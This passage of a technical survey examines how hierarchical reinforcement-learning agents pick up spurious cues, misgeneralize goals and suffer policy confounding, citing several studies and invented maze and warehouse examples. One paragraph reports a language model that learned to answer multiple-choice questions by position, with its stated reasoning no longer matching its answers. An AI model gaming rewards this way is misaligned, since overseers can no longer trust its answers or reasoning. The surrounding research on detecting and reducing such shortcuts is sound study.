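Recovering actions in this way preserves the features that actions change. It would keep an encoder from confusing a robot at the left dock with one at the right dock. But this loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping the label or the lamp, because the robot's actions don't affect them and its movement already reveals which action it took. A manager's choice often depends on a feature that its worker can't change, like the label.

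Some designs filter or sort information instead of relying on one loss to balance it. *TaskSense* (2026) filters out irrelevant parts of the image before the encoder and still reconstructs the rest. Filtering can remove a cue completely, but a filter that misclassifies the label as irrelevant would remove it just as completely. *Dueling World Models* (2026) keeps the distracting information, but the part of the model that predicts the effects of actions can't carry variation that is the same for every action.

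*CausalDreamer* (2026) divides the encoding into four groups, according to whether their contents matter for the reward and whether actions affect them. The reward predictor reads only the two reward-relevant groups. To test the division, the researchers replayed identical movements in front of a different background and measured which numbers in the encoding changed. On two tasks, 79% and 74% of the change fell in the groups meant for irrelevant content, against 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of an undivided encoding. A manager that read only the reward-relevant groups would therefore be less exposed to the background, though about a quarter of the change would still reach it. The background in this test had no bearing on the reward, but the lamp does predict reward in training, so a model that sorted features by their relevance to reward might well classify the lamp as relevant.

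## Sparse reward, few decisions and narrow training tasks

Even a manager with a perfect encoder has to learn which of its inputs matters, and it can learn this only from episodes in which the cue and the determining feature point to different decisions. When reward comes only at the end of an episode, the number of decisions is a poor measure of how much evidence the manager has for telling the two apart. A manager therefore doesn't necessarily have less evidence than a flat policy, even though it makes far fewer decisions.

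### Two hundred rewards at either level

A hypothetical training run has 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The manager picks a subgoal every 100 steps, the environment gives a reward only at the end of each episode, and the cue fails in 2% of episodes.

| | Manager | Flat policy |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in the whole run | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Choices in distinguishing episodes | 2,000 | 200,000 |
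| Final rewards in distinguishing episodes | 200 | 200 |

The flat policy makes a hundred times as many choices, but all 1,000 actions in an episode share one reward, and most of them follow from earlier ones. After a flat agent sets off towards the wrong dock, its next few hundred steps mostly continue the trip, so a final reward of zero is a single piece of evidence against the whole trip. Each learner gets 200 outcomes that provide evidence about the cue. In a batch of 100 episodes, either learner can expect two distinguishing episodes, and about one batch in eight will contain none.

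The number of decisions a manager learns from can depend on the training method. De Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022), in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study a method that treats any place the worker reached as if the manager had ordered it. With an interval of 100 steps, each place counts as a possible order at each of the 100 steps before it. In the invented run, this would turn the manager's 2,000 decisions into about 19 million training examples, but they would still depend on the same 200 final rewards.

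A failure also doesn't show what would have succeeded, so it matters how often the learner tries something else. A manager that departs from the cue 5% of the time will try the other dock in about ten of the 200 distinguishing episodes. A flat policy that explores through independent random moves will almost never try it, because it would have to hold the opposite course by chance for a hundred steps or more. In this respect the manager has better evidence.

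The hierarchy can still be worse off in another way, because it can become skilled before it has much evidence about the goal. A worker like HIRO's would receive 200,000 subgoal rewards in the distinguishing episodes, none of which depends on whether the manager chose the right place. A flat agent with the same sparse task reward gets no extra evidence about the cue either, but it has to learn its skills and its goal from the same rewards. Yang and colleagues conclude from their experiments with tools that capability and susceptibility to shortcuts may rise together. They removed the shortcut with a dense reward that, unlike a worker's subgoal reward, depended on the choice itself. Another language model judged whether the tool was necessary.

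A manager can also have too little data to train its visual network. If it trains its own network only on the images at its decision points, it gets 100,000 images where a flat policy gets 10 million. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the extra images add less information than their number suggests, but the difference could matter if the determining feature is hard to detect. Director avoids this problem because both levels use an encoder trained on every step.

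### How far a reward has to travel

The opposing argument is that having few decisions helps the manager, because the learning algorithm has fewer choices among which to divide credit or blame. Q-learning shows this most simply. After each step, it moves its estimate for the last action towards the reward plus the value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

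where $\alpha$ now stands for the size of the correction. If all estimates start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the final action. The next success along the same path changes the one before it, and so on. A flat agent would need 1,000 such episodes before the reward affected its first action, whereas a manager would need ten before it affected its first subgoal.

Discounting adds to the difference. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004 at the start of the episode, so the difference in value between the right and wrong docks can easily be smaller than the estimation error. If the manager discounts by 0.99 per decision, the reward is still worth 0.90.

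Flat agents can shorten the chain too. A common method keeps a record of recent choices, called an eligibility trace, and applies a share of every new correction to each of them. The share shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at each step, where the designer sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, a choice made ten steps ago gets 6% of the correction, compared with 60% when $\lambda = 1$. However, the version that de Vries and colleagues use cuts the trace whenever the agent departs from the action it currently rates best, which happens often while it explores. A manager's update skips the primitive actions between its decisions and needs no such cut for each of them.

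To isolate this advantage, de Vries and colleagues compared agents with one to four levels in small grid worlds. The agents moved deterministically and received a reward only on reaching a goal square. Each agent stored its estimates in a table with a separate entry for every square, so experience in one square couldn't influence another through a shared network. They varied how far back the agents sent rewards and ran every configuration with 200 random seeds. On average, agents with more levels reached the goal in fewer steps after training, under nearly every setting. But their results varied much more from run to run, and early in training they could do worse than the one-level agent. The table gives the average number of steps before the first reward, for agents with $\lambda = 0.8$.

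| Levels | 20 × 20 grid | 10 × 10 maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 3,300 | 2,525 |
| 2 | 6,528 | 6,318 |
| 3 | 8,254 | 2,914 |
| 4 | 8,406 | 1,663 |

According to De Vries and colleagues, the hierarchical agent starts slowly because its lower levels soon become expert at reaching squares they have visited, while the top level, which hasn't yet found the reward, still picks targets at random. The lower levels then travel efficiently to places far from the goal, and the agent keeps returning to parts of the grid it knows. A flat agent at the same stage just wanders. The researchers attribute this problem to their exploration scheme, in which only the lowest level made deliberate random moves, and other schemes might well avoid it.

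De Vries and colleagues also trained hierarchical agents on experience gathered by a flat policy. In another comparison, they adjusted the settings so that every agent sent rewards back equally far. The hierarchy generally kept its advantage, though each extra level added less when agents learned from the flat policy's experience. Part of the benefit may therefore come from combining partial solutions, but they could not separate this from the benefit of faster credit assignment. Flat agents with $\lambda = 1$ stayed competitive, especially in the smaller worlds, so a good flat method can recover much of the hierarchy's gain.

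The experiment shows that a hierarchy can learn faster from sparse reward, but its grids contained no spurious cue, and agents with a separate entry for each square have little opportunity to learn a general rule about one. In the invented run, faster credit assignment would link the 200 failures to the decisions that caused them sooner, but the 9,800 ordinary episodes would also reinforce the cue sooner, so the ratio would remain 49 to 1.

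### What an error bound counts

Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, make a more general case that a hierarchy needs less data. They consider an agent that learns to reach any given goal from a fixed set of $N$ recorded steps. For a flat policy, the worst-case shortfall in expected reward, $\epsilon$, scales as

$$\epsilon_{\text{flat}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{\lvert S\rvert\,\lvert G\rvert\,\lvert A\rvert\,\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^3 N}},$$

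where $\lvert S\rvert$, $\lvert G\rvert$ and $\lvert A\rvert$ are the numbers of states, goals and primitive actions, and $\kappa$ measures how badly the data cover the best behaviour. For a hierarchy whose manager acts every $n$ steps on average, the bound has one term for each level:

$$\epsilon_{\text{hier}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{\lvert C_h\rvert\,\lvert\Omega\rvert\,\kappa_h}{(1-\gamma^n)^3 N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\lvert C_l\rvert\,\lvert A\rvert\,n^3\,\kappa_l}{N}}.$$

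Here $\Omega$ is the set of options, and $C_h$ and $C_l$ are the groups of situations that the manager and the worker, respectively, treat as the same.

The bounds depend on the horizon through $\gamma$ and $n$. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $n = 100$, the horizon contributes a factor of about 31,600 to the flat bound but only 34 to the manager's term, because $1-\gamma^n$ is about 0.095 while $1-\gamma$ is 0.001. The worker's term contributes a factor of 1,000 through $n^3$, so if everything else were equal, most of the remaining error would come from the worker. The interval $n$ also has to suit the task. If no useful skills of length $n$ exist and the manager needs an option for every possible sequence of primitive actions, it needs more than a million options even with four actions and ten steps. Wibault and colleagues show that a hierarchy would then need more data than a flat policy.

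The number of contexts, $\lvert C_h\rvert$, can be much smaller than the number of state-goal pairs. A maze with 1,000 squares has a million pairs, since any square can be the goal. If the manager only chooses among eight compass directions, those pairs fall into eight groups, one for each best direction.

An agent can also use fewer options. "Go to the corner directly ahead" is a single option that works throughout a building, while options like "go to corner A" have to be learned separately for each corner. Wibault and colleagues call an option like "go to the corner directly ahead" relativised, and it lets the agent learn one skill using data from many places.

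The coverage term $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy makes a choice in some situation and how often the data contain that choice there. Suppose the best policy turns left at each of two junctions 2% of the time, and the data contain that turn 4% of the time at one junction but only 0.01% at the other. The ratio at the second junction is 200. If the agent treats the junctions as the same, the ratio falls to about 1, because plentiful data from one make up for scarce data from the other.

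The derivation assumes a finite number of states and actions, with at most two possible next states after any action. It also assumes that the situations in each of the manager's groups share the same best option, and those in each of the worker's groups share the same best action. This grouping assumption matters most for shortcuts. In the docks example, an encoder that sorts parcels by label and one that sorts them by the lamp both produce two groups. Both have the same number of contexts and options, and both could have excellent coverage. The formula would therefore give the same encouraging result for both, although it doesn't apply to the lamp encoder, which violates the grouping assumption.

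A policy can learn a shortcut even when the grouping is correct, because the bound concerns average reward in the training problem. In the invented run, if success earns 1 and failure 0, a policy that always follows the cue falls short of the best by only 0.02, so it satisfies a guarantee that $\epsilon$ is below 0.04. The error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it requires four times as much data. If the cue never fails in training, no value of $\epsilon$ rules the shortcut out. The formulas are also upper limits with unstated constants, so a smaller bound for the hierarchy doesn't prove that its actual error is smaller.

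Wibault and colleagues tested two algorithms built on these ideas against flat and older hierarchical methods, on 15 simulated tasks in which robots move through mazes or handle objects. None of the tasks tested for shortcuts. Averaged over all the tasks, both new algorithms succeeded at least 10 percentage points more often than any other method. The results for individual tasks fit the warning about grouping. One algorithm estimates the worker's progress only from the displacement between its position and its target, so it can't distinguish two points separated by a wall from two points with the same displacement in open space. In a maze with a simple point-shaped robot, that algorithm succeeded 16% of the time, while the other, which doesn't rely on displacement alone, succeeded 48% of the time. Wibault and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to the lost information. The flat method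 had the highest average in the one maze with random transitions, which falls outside the theory's deterministic setting.

### How much variety breaks a shortcut

The invented run's 2% has a counterpart in CoinRun. In experiments from 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained flat agents and varied the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to run past it to the end of the level, and larger shares reduced the failure further. An agent trained on 100,000 levels would have seen about 2,000 with a randomly placed coin. That is ten times the number of distinguishing episodes in the invented run, and the agent could attempt each level more than once.

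In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead varied the range of positions where the coin could appear in training, again with flat agents. In the original setting, where the coin was always at the right-hand end, the trained agent earned almost the same reward in test levels whether or not the coin was visible. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. The researchers moved the coin in steps of a tenth of the level, so this agent had seen only three positions, all near the end, but in two-thirds of its training levels the coin was not at the end. Frequent small gaps between the coin and the end of the level prevented the shortcut here, as rarer but larger gaps did for Langosco and colleagues.

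Failure rates in CoinRun need a baseline, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured this while promoting their company's own training method. Their standard agent, which had only seen coins at the end, got 59.13% of randomly placed coins. A crude policy that kept moving and jumping to the right got 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so a success rate near 60% is compatible with almost complete indifference to the coin. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent for which the coin is invisible, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.)

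The baseline also shows that the agents had little reward to gain from learning the proper rule. The rule's average benefit in training is the share of episodes that distinguish it from the shortcut, multiplied by the average reward the shortcut loses in each of them. If running right still collects 55% of misplaced coins, misplacing 2% of coins lowers the shortcut's overall success rate by less than one percentage point. It is fairly encouraging that such a small difference was enough to change the agents' behaviour.

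Other settings needed a larger share of distinguishing episodes to break the shortcut, so no single share works everywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then with the cheese anywhere in a gradually larger region around that corner. Performance with randomly placed cheese improved as the region grew, but the agent still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Yang and colleagues found that their tool shortcut largely disappeared only when the match between tag and task fell below about 80%, so that the two disagreed in more than one case out of five. A needless search barely reduced their agent's accuracy, so even frequent disagreements did little to discourage the shortcut.

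Variety in places or colours doesn't help if training is narrow in time. Shah and colleagues describe a grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. During the first 25 steps monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is sensible. An agent that trained on episodes of 25 steps kept collecting shields in longer episodes, after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples as a result. One that trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one that trained on 200. The short-episode agent had received reward for apples and never for shields, but it had hardly ever met a situation in which shields were useless. (An agent's settled habits can narrow its experience in a similar way.)

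*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes training that seeks out distinguishing levels. In both of its cheese mazes, agents scored highly on ordinary levels under every training method and every mixture of levels, including those that produced the wrong goal.

In a hierarchy, one level's training can be much more varied than the other's. Over one run in a single maze, a manager may send its worker to thousands of different places. The worker's target keeps moving, as the coin did in the successful CoinRun experiments, which should discourage the worker from heading for one fixed spot. The manager learns only from the final goal, and if that goal stays in one place, the manager gets no evidence that it could move, however varied the worker's training is. A flat agent in the same maze would also lack that evidence.

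### What decides when reward can't

If the cue and the determining feature always agree in training, a rule based on either earns the same reward in every episode. Adding more episodes of the same kind, rewarding the same outcomes more densely or shortening the chain of decisions does not change this. Which rule the learner acquires then depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rules it learns most easily, and, as Shah and colleagues point out, on accidents such as a network's random initial weights.

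They illustrate this with an invented flight-booking program that doesn't use a neural network. The program observes a customer choose flights twice and looks for weights on cost, number of stops and night travel that explain both choices. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain her choices equally well, because in both cases she was mainly avoiding a stop. If the program uses those weights, it will later book her an expensive flight at night.

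Shah and colleagues also report a case that nobody designed as a demonstration. A flat agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it sometimes had a partner that always visited them in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than a random policy. Its inputs included its recent rewards, so it could in principle have used them to detect the losses, but training had never required it to stop following.

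The same thing can happen to a language model. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always option A. The reward was accurate for every question, but the model learned to answer by position, and its written reasoning stopped matching the answers it chose.

Researchers have some evidence about which features learners prefer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it mostly followed colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines such preferences more systematically. Its agents had coherent preferences in new situations, favouring objects that shared certain features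 with the training goal over objects that shared others.

When the agents trained on one goal and then another, they continued to value features of the first goal even if the second lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The study links this to gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others, as the lamp can suppress learning of the label. A cue that helped a manager in its first task could therefore slow its learning of the determining feature in the next. Training a new manager for each task while keeping the worker would avoid carrying over the old manager's preferences, though the worker's skills might still favour some choices.

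A preference for simple rules probably also plays a part. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) studies this preference in networks that learn from labelled examples. It is often useful, because many real patterns are simple, but it does harm when the simplest pattern in the data is spurious. Its strength depends partly on the activation function, the formula that each unit of a network applies to its input, so designers can adjust it, at least in supervised learning. The researchers did this by learning new activation functions for particular datasets, with shortcut learning among their test cases.

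Two networks trained on the same episodes may rely on different cues. The CoinRun agent had a policy that chose its actions and a critic that estimated the value of each state, both built on a shared visual network. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic assigned its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and that the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When they made the wall permeable, the agent reached it in 114 trials, and in all of them it moved through the wall and continued right, away from the positions the critic valued most. In a hierarchy, each level has a policy and often a critic, so one training run could leave several networks relying on different cues.

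## Spurious correlations created by the agents' own behaviour

A spurious cue can arise even when the training tasks do not favour it. An agent that has learned a good way to do a task keeps meeting the same few situations, and otherwise unrelated features can become correlated across them. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own policy is the confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other.

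One example is an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The shorter route to the coffee machine is along a corridor, so the robot enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. One day the corridor is blocked, and the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy. It had learned to associate the printer room with an order for copies, but the two were linked only because it usually took the shorter route to the coffee machine.

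### A signal at the start of a maze

The main test case is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a small maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gets 1 point for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 at every step. It always observes its location but sees the signal only on the first square. Its input includes a stack of past observations, so it can remember the signal.

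Early in training the agent wanders, and it may arrive at any square after either signal. Its location then reveals nothing about the right goal, and it has to use the signal. Later it finds a short path to each goal, for instance the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. From then on, every visit to the upper path follows a green signal. Location now carries the same information as the signal, and the agent can forget the signal without losing any reward. (Other routes are equally short, but the habit is safe only if the agent's two paths don't overlap.)

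To break the habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, where the agent slides from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. The signal and the goals stay the same, and the agent could have walked the same route in the original maze. But agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience, could no longer choose the correct goal.

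To see how this came about, the researchers switched only the signal in the agent's stack of observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced these probabilities near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps this influence had disappeared, while the signal's influence on the first move had grown. The agent had learned to use the signal near the goals and then lost the ability because its later experience didn't require it.

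Agents with memory don't always suffer this loss. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) tested two trained agents in a similar maze, where a tile of grass or sand at the start showed which end held the reward. Both agents chose the correct end at least 97% of the time. When pushed to the opposite wall shortly before the turn, the agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The agent without memory did so with probability 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand, because it had been using the wall it walked along as a substitute for memory. It had no alternative, whereas the PPO agents in the Frozen T-Maze had the signal in their input and stopped using it.

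Storing information in one's surroundings can also be sensible. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to find a goal in a grid. Agents that could see the shortest path marked on the floor earned more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than agents without the marking did with 64. The paper defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier, as a folded page shows that someone has read that far. In the Frozen T-Maze, a location guarantees an earlier observation only while the agent keeps to its usual paths.

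### Enough for one policy, but not for all

Suau and colleagues' full and weaker requirements for predicting rewards and transitions make this precise. Let $s$ be the full state, including the history if the agent needs it, and let $\Phi(s)$ be the variables that the agent keeps. The representation is Markov if, for all states $s$ and $s'$ and all actions $a$,

$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'':\,\Phi(s'')=\Phi(s')} T(s''\mid s,a) = \Pr(\Phi(s')\mid\Phi(s),a),$$

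where $R$ is the reward and $T$ the probability of moving to a state. The weaker version, called $\pi$-Markov, requires these equations only for the states that one policy $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there.

A Markov representation is minimal if the agent can't drop any of its variables. In the Frozen T-Maze, the minimal representation consists of the signal and the current location. Suau and colleagues prove that a $\pi$-Markov representation sometimes needs fewer variables. Under the best policy in the maze, location alone is enough from the first step onwards. A policy of standing still needs no variables, since nothing changes.

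They also prove that whenever a policy can manage with fewer variables in this way, confounding is the reason. Their test compares what the agent observes with what would happen under an intervention, written "do":

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or the same inequality for transitions. An agent that walks to the green goal under its usual policy always earns 1 point there. If an experimenter puts the agent on that square, it may earn 1 or lose 1, depending on the signal. The proof is short. Without any such difference, the smaller representation would be Markov for every policy, which contradicts the assumption that no variable could go.

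A settled policy can also make otherwise useless variables informative. In an example called Watch the Time, the agent always starts from the same square and takes the same route around some penalty squares. The number of elapsed steps then determines its position, so it can choose each move by the step count and ignore where it is. If it were delayed once, it would make every later move from the wrong square.

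### Experiments and partial remedies

Suau and colleagues ran experiments in the Frozen T-Maze and two other grid worlds, with 10 random seeds each.

| Environment | What the right action depends on | What is enough on the usual path | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Location and the signal at the start | Location | Ice moves the agent to the other path |
| Key2Door | Location and whether the agent has fetched a key from the start of a corridor | Location | The agent starts near the door, without the key |
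| Diversion | Column and row | Column | A sign forces the agent into the lower row |

In Diversion, the agent observes its column and row at every step, so the problem doesn't depend on missing information or memory.

The researchers compared PPO with DQN, which trains a neural network by Q-learning on past experience stored in a replay buffer. In all three environments, PPO's score in the changed version rose at first, then fell as the agent committed to one path, even though the agent still did well in the original. DQN, with a buffer of 100,000 steps, did as well as possible in both versions. Its buffer still held experience from earlier, less settled policies, in which location and signal often disagreed. When the buffer held only the latest 10,000 steps, DQN's performance in the maze with ice declined too.

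Random behaviour helped in some cases. With the small buffer, DQN kept its performance in the Frozen T-Maze if it continued to take 10% of its actions at random. PPO kept its performance there if the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Noise also helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door, probably because a few random steps near the key rarely lead an agent to travel the whole corridor without the key.

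*Direct Advantage Estimation* and its companion methods use replay, learning from stored pieces of old trajectories. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the missing earlier part of a trajectory can act as a confounder. Suppose an old policy remembered a signal and always turned correctly, and a new learner without memory receives only the last few steps of each run. Every stored turn earned a reward, so both turns look good, but the learner would be right only half the time because it can't tell which signal appeared earlier in the run.

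These worlds are deliberately tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much policy confounding matters in realistic ones. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) provides some evidence from simulated robots. Lan and colleagues trained 160 agents and started each from the middle of other agents' successful runs. On a humanoid robot, PPO agents fell in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of tests that began from another PPO agent's states. Each agent kept its balance with its own fixed posture and often couldn't recover from another agent's. On a four-legged robot, which is easier to balance, failure rates were at most about 10%.

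Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding. It could also be lack of practice, since an agent may fall from an unfamiliar posture without relying on any cue. Lan and colleagues' training method, which works in either case, restarts some episodes from states the agent visited earlier. It cut failures by more than two-thirds in most settings for SAC, another common algorithm.

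### Why subtracting a baseline weakens the habit

A standard part of many learning algorithms also turns out to reduce policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust the probability of each action the agent tried according to how good the result was. They can measure this by the raw value $Q(s,a)$, or by the advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(\Phi(s)),$$

where the baseline $V(\Phi(s))$ is the average value of all situations that look the same to the agent. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy, which is the usual reason for doing so.

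Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, shows that the advantage can also be written as

$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\big).$$

Here $P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ is the share of visits to this description in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the other state-action combinations. The baseline includes the combination's own value with weight $P$, so subtracting the baseline leaves a factor of $1-P$, which makes the update smaller as the combination becomes more common.

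Suau works this out for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can observe whether it has the key, but its representation keeps only the agent's location. The table covers moving right towards the door from the square next to it.

| How often the agent takes the best action | Visits to this square with the key | Advantage with the key ($Q=1$) | Advantage without the key ($Q=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
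| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With raw values, every successful visit produces a full-sized update toward moving right, even when the agent almost always moves right already. A mistaken attempt without the key has a value of zero and produces no update. With advantages, routine successes barely change the policy, while rare mistakes change it a lot. The two methods give the same update on average, but training uses small batches, and in many of them the agent has the key on every visit. With raw values, the large updates from those batches can teach the network to move right from that square whether or not the agent has the key.

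In all three grid worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the changed version, while agents trained on raw values did poorly in the changed one. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, gave similar results. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages still used the signal throughout the maze after 100,000 steps. They also kept taking a variety of paths, while agents trained on raw values settled on one path per signal. Part of the benefit may therefore come from more varied experience rather than the weighting itself, and the experiments don't separate the two.

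The earlier PPO agents had used advantages and still developed the habit. Suau suggests that this was because most versions of PPO normalize advantages, rescaling them in each batch to a standard size. If a batch contains only routine successes, rescaling makes their tiny advantages large again. Agents trained with normalization did badly in the changed version of Key2Door. Larger batches helped agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

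The formula assumes that the algorithm estimates $Q$ at least partly from actual outcomes, because an estimate that comes only from a network could ignore the same variables as the policy. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. A larger update for a rare event is useful only if the event occurs, and in the bottom row of the table, the agent stands beside the door without the key in at most about one visit in a thousand.

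### A worker that never slips

Suau and colleagues studied flat agents, so the following claims about two-level agents are inferences. In a hierarchy, the manager's observations depend on where the worker takes it. A reliable worker may therefore leave the manager without the experience it needs to learn that location and signal are different.

In a hypothetical T-maze, a manager directs a worker. At the start, the manager sees a green or purple signal and orders the worker into the upper or lower corridor. At the far end of the corridor, it orders the worker to the green or purple goal, and it can base this choice on its current location and its memory of the signal. If the manager always chooses the upper corridor after green and the lower one after purple, and the worker always obeys, location matches the signal whenever the manager chooses a goal. A rule based on location alone therefore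 earns full reward.

Suppose that the worker slips into the other corridor in 1% of 10,000 episodes. This produces about 100 distinguishing visits, in which the manager has green in memory but is in the corridor it associates with purple, or the reverse, whereas a perfect worker produces none. The slips are still weak evidence, because choosing by location loses 2 points in each of these visits, or only 0.02 points per episode on average, and about 37% of batches of 100 episodes contain no slip. A slip is also informative only if it leads somewhere that separates the cue from the determining feature, so a worker that stops halfway along the correct corridor provides no such evidence.

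Flat agents have this problem too, because they also become more reliable as they train, though a worker with its own subgoal reward can become reliable sooner.

The manager can make up for the lack of worker errors by exploring. If it deliberately orders the wrong corridor in 5% of episodes, it gets about 500 distinguishing visits. In Key2Door, if the manager sometimes ordered the worker straight to the door, the worker would regularly arrive without the key. The benefit lasts only as long as the manager keeps exploring.

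### Frozen workers and workers that keep learning

Florensa and colleagues trained their manager on frozen skills and left joint training for later research. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) also freezes the low-level policy. In the constructed maze, a frozen worker slips 1% of the time throughout training, so the manager still gets about 10 distinguishing visits in its final 1,000 episodes, when it is most likely to have settled into a habit.

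A worker that learns alongside the manager produces most of its slips early, when they are less useful as evidence. If its slip rate falls steadily from 10% to zero over the 10,000 episodes, it slips about 500 times, five times as often as the frozen worker, but only about five of those slips occur in the last 1,000 episodes. The early slips may teach the manager to use the signal, but the PPO agents in the Frozen T-Maze also learned to use it and later lost that ability. A frozen worker that never slips is worse than both of these workers, unless the manager explores.

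A large replay buffer would preserve the early slips, but training the manager and worker together makes this harder. As the worker changes, the same order leads to different results, so the manager's stored experience becomes obsolete, according to *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (2024). *HILONet* (2020) therefore recommends a small replay buffer for the manager and slower updates than for the worker, although a large buffer helped DQN against policy confounding. Many newer methods avoid part of this conflict by training the levels separately, according to *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026).

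Relabelling stored orders, as in the method de Vries and colleagues studied, may keep both benefits. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) uses relabelling to train the manager as though the worker were already optimal, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) explains. If the manager ordered the upper corridor and the worker reached the lower one, the buffer records an order for the lower corridor. This keeps the old experience usable as the worker improves and preserves the evidence about the signal, because the manager's choice of goal still starts from the lower corridor after a green signal.

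### Committing while the signal is visible

A manager can avoid the shortcut by choosing only once. If it sees the green signal and immediately orders the worker to the green goal, it never has to choose from the middle of the maze, so it can't use location in place of the signal. The worker receives the order at every step, so the order serves as the memory of the signal.

The manager's commitment to a choice has to last until the worker arrives. In Suau and colleagues' diagram of the maze, the agent reaches a goal at step 8, so a manager that decides every eight steps would choose only at the start. But ice makes the route longer, so the manager would have to choose again before the worker arrived, from an unusual place where location is most misleading. An option that ends only on arrival avoids this problem. In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, the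 manager also learns when to end a skill. This is more flexible, but a misleading location can then influence each decision to continue or stop.

Commitment can also shift the shortcut from the manager to the worker. If every order for the green goal takes the worker along the upper corridor, the worker may learn to ignore the order once it is there and head for the nearest goal. The worker would then fail when there is ice, even though the manager had chosen correctly. Training the worker to reach both goals from both corridors would prevent this, and is easier to do before the manager's learned behaviour determines where the worker goes.

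Long commitments make the system slower to correct itself. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. If a manager decides every 100 steps, its worker will have an outdated subgoal for an average of 50 steps after the situation changes. As a compromise, the manager can decide often but receive its earlier orders as part of its input, as in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*. A slip changes the manager's location but not the order it gave, so "upper corridor" would still record that the signal was green. But the order and the location agree in ordinary episodes, so the manager may still learn to rely on location.

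## How the encoding of subgoals and options misleads the manager

A manager can represent its situation accurately and still choose badly, because it can act only through the subgoals or options that its worker can carry out. Klissarov and colleagues note that restricting an agent to a fixed set of options may exclude the best behaviour. A learned encoding of subgoals can have the same effect if it assigns the same code to two targets that need different movements. Some of the resulting failures look like shortcuts, even though the manager isn't relying on any cue.

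### When two targets share a code

If the encoding gives the left and right docks the same code, the warehouse manager can read every label correctly and still give the worker the same order for every parcel. A worker that can't see the labels will then take half of the parcels to the wrong dock. Training the manager for longer would not help, because it has no order that distinguishes the two docks.

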